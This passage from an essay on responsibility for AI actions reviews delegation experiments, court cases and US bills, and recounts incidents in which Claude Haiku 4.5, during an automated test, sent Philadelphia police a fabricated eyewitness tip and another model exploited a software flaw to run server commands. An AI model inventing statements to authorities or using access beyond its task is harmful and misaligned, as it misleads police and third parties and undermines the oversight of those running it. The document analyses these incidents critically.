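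The other experiment, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured behaviour rather than blame. Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead set a general goal, such as maximising profit, for a machine that did the reporting, only 12% to 16% were honest. People seem to find it easier to cheat when they don't have to tell the lie themselves or explicitly ask for it. This supports Bryson's concern that people use machines to distance themselves from what they do, whether or not anyone else is fooled.

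The 2025 studies improve on the earlier ones by measuring how a machine's involvement affects the responsibility assigned to the people around it. But none of these experiments can show that blame is changing over time, because each measured its participants' judgments at a single time. Lima's participants answered before ChatGPT existed and were judging a program that produced a risk score. People might react differently to a chatbot that apologises in fluent English. To measure a trend, researchers would need to ask similar people the same questions about the same cases several years apart.

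### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its developer, Anthropic, was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields blank. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

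The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. It notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and published its account two days later.

That account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers several other incidents, including one in which a model exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It wrote that the model that sent the tip seemed only to be producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to reach a goal. The company also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

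The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for an "unacceptable" delay in detecting and reporting the tip, and officials met the company's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). In Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the department says that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. Some journalists make the model the subject of their headlines, as in Sinkewicz's *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (2026). But "fabricates" can describe a cause without assigning blame, much as people say that a faulty smoke alarm "lies".

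It's less clear who could be penalised. In Pennsylvania, it's a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing you have none. If a temporary worker had typed the same message, a prosecutor would have had a good case. The law applies to people and, where relevant, to corporations, so the model can't be guilty. Anthropic says its staff did not learn of the tip for ten weeks, so it would be hard to prove that anyone at the company knew it was false when the model sent it. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune reports any charge or fine.

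### What the three views make of the tip

A capacity-first philosopher would start with the model. On List's conditions, the model needed enough information to judge what it was doing. It probably had that information, because the page was about a real murder and the form was for contacting the police. It also needed to be able to judge that inventing a witness was wrong, and to stop because of that judgment. The same model would presumably output "yes" if asked whether it is wrong to lie to detectives, but that is weak evidence, because its ability to answer correctly in a conversation may have played no part in what it did on the website.

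Anthropic's explanation resembles the excuse of a worker who says he thought a form was a dummy and was filling it in for practice. If the model is exempt from responsibility, it needs no excuse, and the explanation is only a diagnosis of what went wrong. Anthropic can offer that diagnosis without taking a position on whether its model could be to blame.

On the practice-first view, what matters is whom people made demands of. The police demanded better conduct from Anthropic, which gave reasons and promised changes. Nothing in the coverage suggests that anybody wanted an apology from Claude. The company said it would modify its training and build tools to block similar actions, which is an example of what Strawson calls the objective attitude. This incident, at least, gives no sign that people have begun to include language models as participants. A practice-first philosopher who thinks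 the models should be included would have to argue that Claude was a fitting target for demands and that the police overlooked it.

A defender of the choice view would ask what blaming Anthropic achieves. Pressure on the company can prevent a repeat, because it wrote the instructions and could have forbidden the model to submit forms. Blaming the model would add little. However, Anthropic announced its main precautions in the same report that disclosed the incident, so the public criticism that followed can't have caused them, although the company may have expected it.

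The police had the tip in their records for more than two months without knowing that a machine had sent it. They found out because Anthropic looked for such cases and told them. If the penalty for a disclosed incident is large and outsiders are unlikely to discover it, a company has a reason not to look for incidents. A sensible rule would punish concealment much more severely than the original mistake. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed the disclosure but said that it showed the need for independent verification by third parties.

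### Courts look for someone who can answer

Courts and tribunals have been unreceptive to the idea that a machine is the responsible party. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. When Moffatt brought a claim, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether the words came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$800.

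A much larger case went to a federal jury in Miami in August 2025. In 2019 a Tesla driver using Autopilot reached for a phone he had dropped, and the car ran through a junction in Key Largo, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and its verdict required the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

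The jurors almost certainly thought Autopilot played some part in the crash, since they held Tesla partly responsible for it. But the percentages of responsibility they assigned add up to 100 without any for the software, and the punitive damages punished the company. Even if some of the jurors felt an urge to punish the machine, as many of Lima's participants did, the legal procedure gave them no way to act on it. Verdicts like this therefore can't show that ordinary people have no such urge.

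### Bills and laws

Legislatures have been more explicit about the status of AI. The table shows where some of the main American measures stood in early December 2026, or at the latest date available.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws | Rule out legal personhood for AI | In force, passed in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| California's AB 316 | Stops defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
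| Kentucky proposal | Would confirm that AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026, before the 2027 session |
| New Jersey's A5607 | Would treat chatbots as consumer products | In an Assembly committee on 17 November |
| Federal SAFE AI Act | Would make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models | Discussion draft on 4 December |
| Delaware's "Artificial Intelligence Company" | Would let AI agents manage companies | Draft, not yet introduced on 19 November |

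These measures could reflect a settled moral view that machines aren't responsible for anything, or they could simply decide who bears the cost of an accident, as the law of deodands once did. Which of these is true differs from one measure to another.

### Saying that AI is not a person

The laws that deny AI personhood are the most likely to express a moral view, since "person" is a moral word as well as a legal one, but their wording suggests other concerns. Idaho's law also denies personhood to environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects. Utah's list includes bodies of water, plants, the weather and astronomical objects. The legislators were probably thinking about lawsuits on behalf of rivers, and had not examined what an AI system can understand. The same states still treat corporations as persons, so their laws don't limit personhood to beings with minds of their own.

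Such a law would also apply to future systems, however capable, so a philosopher who thinks responsibility depends on an agent's capacities and supports the law today might later have to oppose it.

Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington, Kentucky, wants to pass a bill confirming that AI can't be a person or shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes the aim as making sure that people can't avoid criminal responsibility just because they used AI to carry out the crime. Kentucky's next regular legislative session begins in January 2027.

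The two halves of the proposal are independent, because Kentucky can convict people who commit crimes with AI without deciding whether AI is a person. Criminal law has long held that someone who sends a small child through a window to steal a purse is guilty of the theft, because the child is an "innocent agent". If an AI system is like the child, its user is already guilty, and if it were instead a responsible agent, the user would still be guilty, as someone who hires a burglar is. Cases like the one in Philadelphia, where no human intended the act, are harder, and a rule about people who use AI to carry out crimes wouldn't help with them.

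Under California's AB 316, defendants in civil cases can't defend themselves by saying that an AI system acted on its own. Suppose Tom lets an AI agent order food for Ruth's cat, and it orders something poisonous. If Ruth sued him in California, he could still use other defences, such as that nobody could have foreseen the order or that the shop was partly at fault. The law leaves open whether the agent did anything wrong, and makes the answer irrelevant to Tom's liability.

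### Chatbots as products

New Jersey's bill would have the clearest effect on costs. According to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026), chatbot providers would have a duty to ensure that their chatbots don't injure users, and could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill would also cover businesses that offer chatbots they didn't develop. Members of the Assembly introduced it on 5 October, and a committee approved it two weeks later by five votes to one, with one abstention.

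In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

Strict liability of this kind mostly doesn't depend on fault, so it is hard to read as a judgment of blame. The reason to make a careful provider pay must be that it can spread the cost or find ways to prevent the next injury. Another bill the New Jersey legislature is considering, A5090, is closer to ordinary blame. It would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation on companies that fail to prevent certain kinds of harmful conduct, but a company could defend itself by showing that it had made reasonable efforts.

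Supporters of A5607 nonetheless talk about it in moral terms, which they apply to the companies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, one of three advocacy groups that wrote the model bill A5607 follows, wants to force technology companies "to act more responsibly". The model bill treats chatbots as products, not people, which implies that a chatbot isn't to blame for the harm. But A5607 would work just as well if that were false, because the law could make a provider pay for a chatbot's mistakes even if the chatbot were a moral agent, just as it makes employers pay for their staff's mistakes.

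The duty in New Jersey's bill is owed to users, so it would not have helped the Philadelphia police, who never used Claude. The draft SAFE AI Act might have helped them, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). But the police would still have needed to show that a message in a spam folder had caused them some loss. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would take effect only after eighteen months.

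### A company with an AI manager

Delaware is considering letting AI agents legally manage companies. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Luna, an AI agent that runs a small shop in San Francisco, where it decides on stock and prices and hires the staff. Under Delaware's draft, an agent like Luna could be the legally recognised manager of a new type of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company, which the state would first test under supervision. Many of the records these companies gave regulators would be exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, describes what appears to be the same plan as needing only one human.

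Making an AI agent a company's manager would not make it a legal person, and the company could still be sued. But the human manager of a Delaware company normally owes it duties of care and loyalty, and one who steals from it or wrecks it through gross carelessness may have to pay personally. An AI agent has no money to pay with, like the electronic persons discussed earlier, and no career to lose. The law would give it a role that normally comes with personal responsibility while leaving unclear who takes on that responsibility. Holding the one remaining human responsible may be unfair, since that person could not follow thousands of decisions a day. If nobody is responsible, the owners have less reason to choose their manager carefully.

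James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, raised a related objection. He argued that the new type of company would help its human owners escape legal responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by the AI, according to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026). TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to ask for documents about the plan.

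Comer and Camuel belong to different parties and object to different things, but both worry that people will use machines to avoid responsibility. This worry is probably the closest the current measures come to a settled moral view, and the tribunal in the Air Canada case took much the same view. Delaware's draft shows that legislators can still disagree about how much to let machines do. Because the shared worry is about human beings, someone could hold it while believing either that no machine will ever be responsible or that some machine already is.
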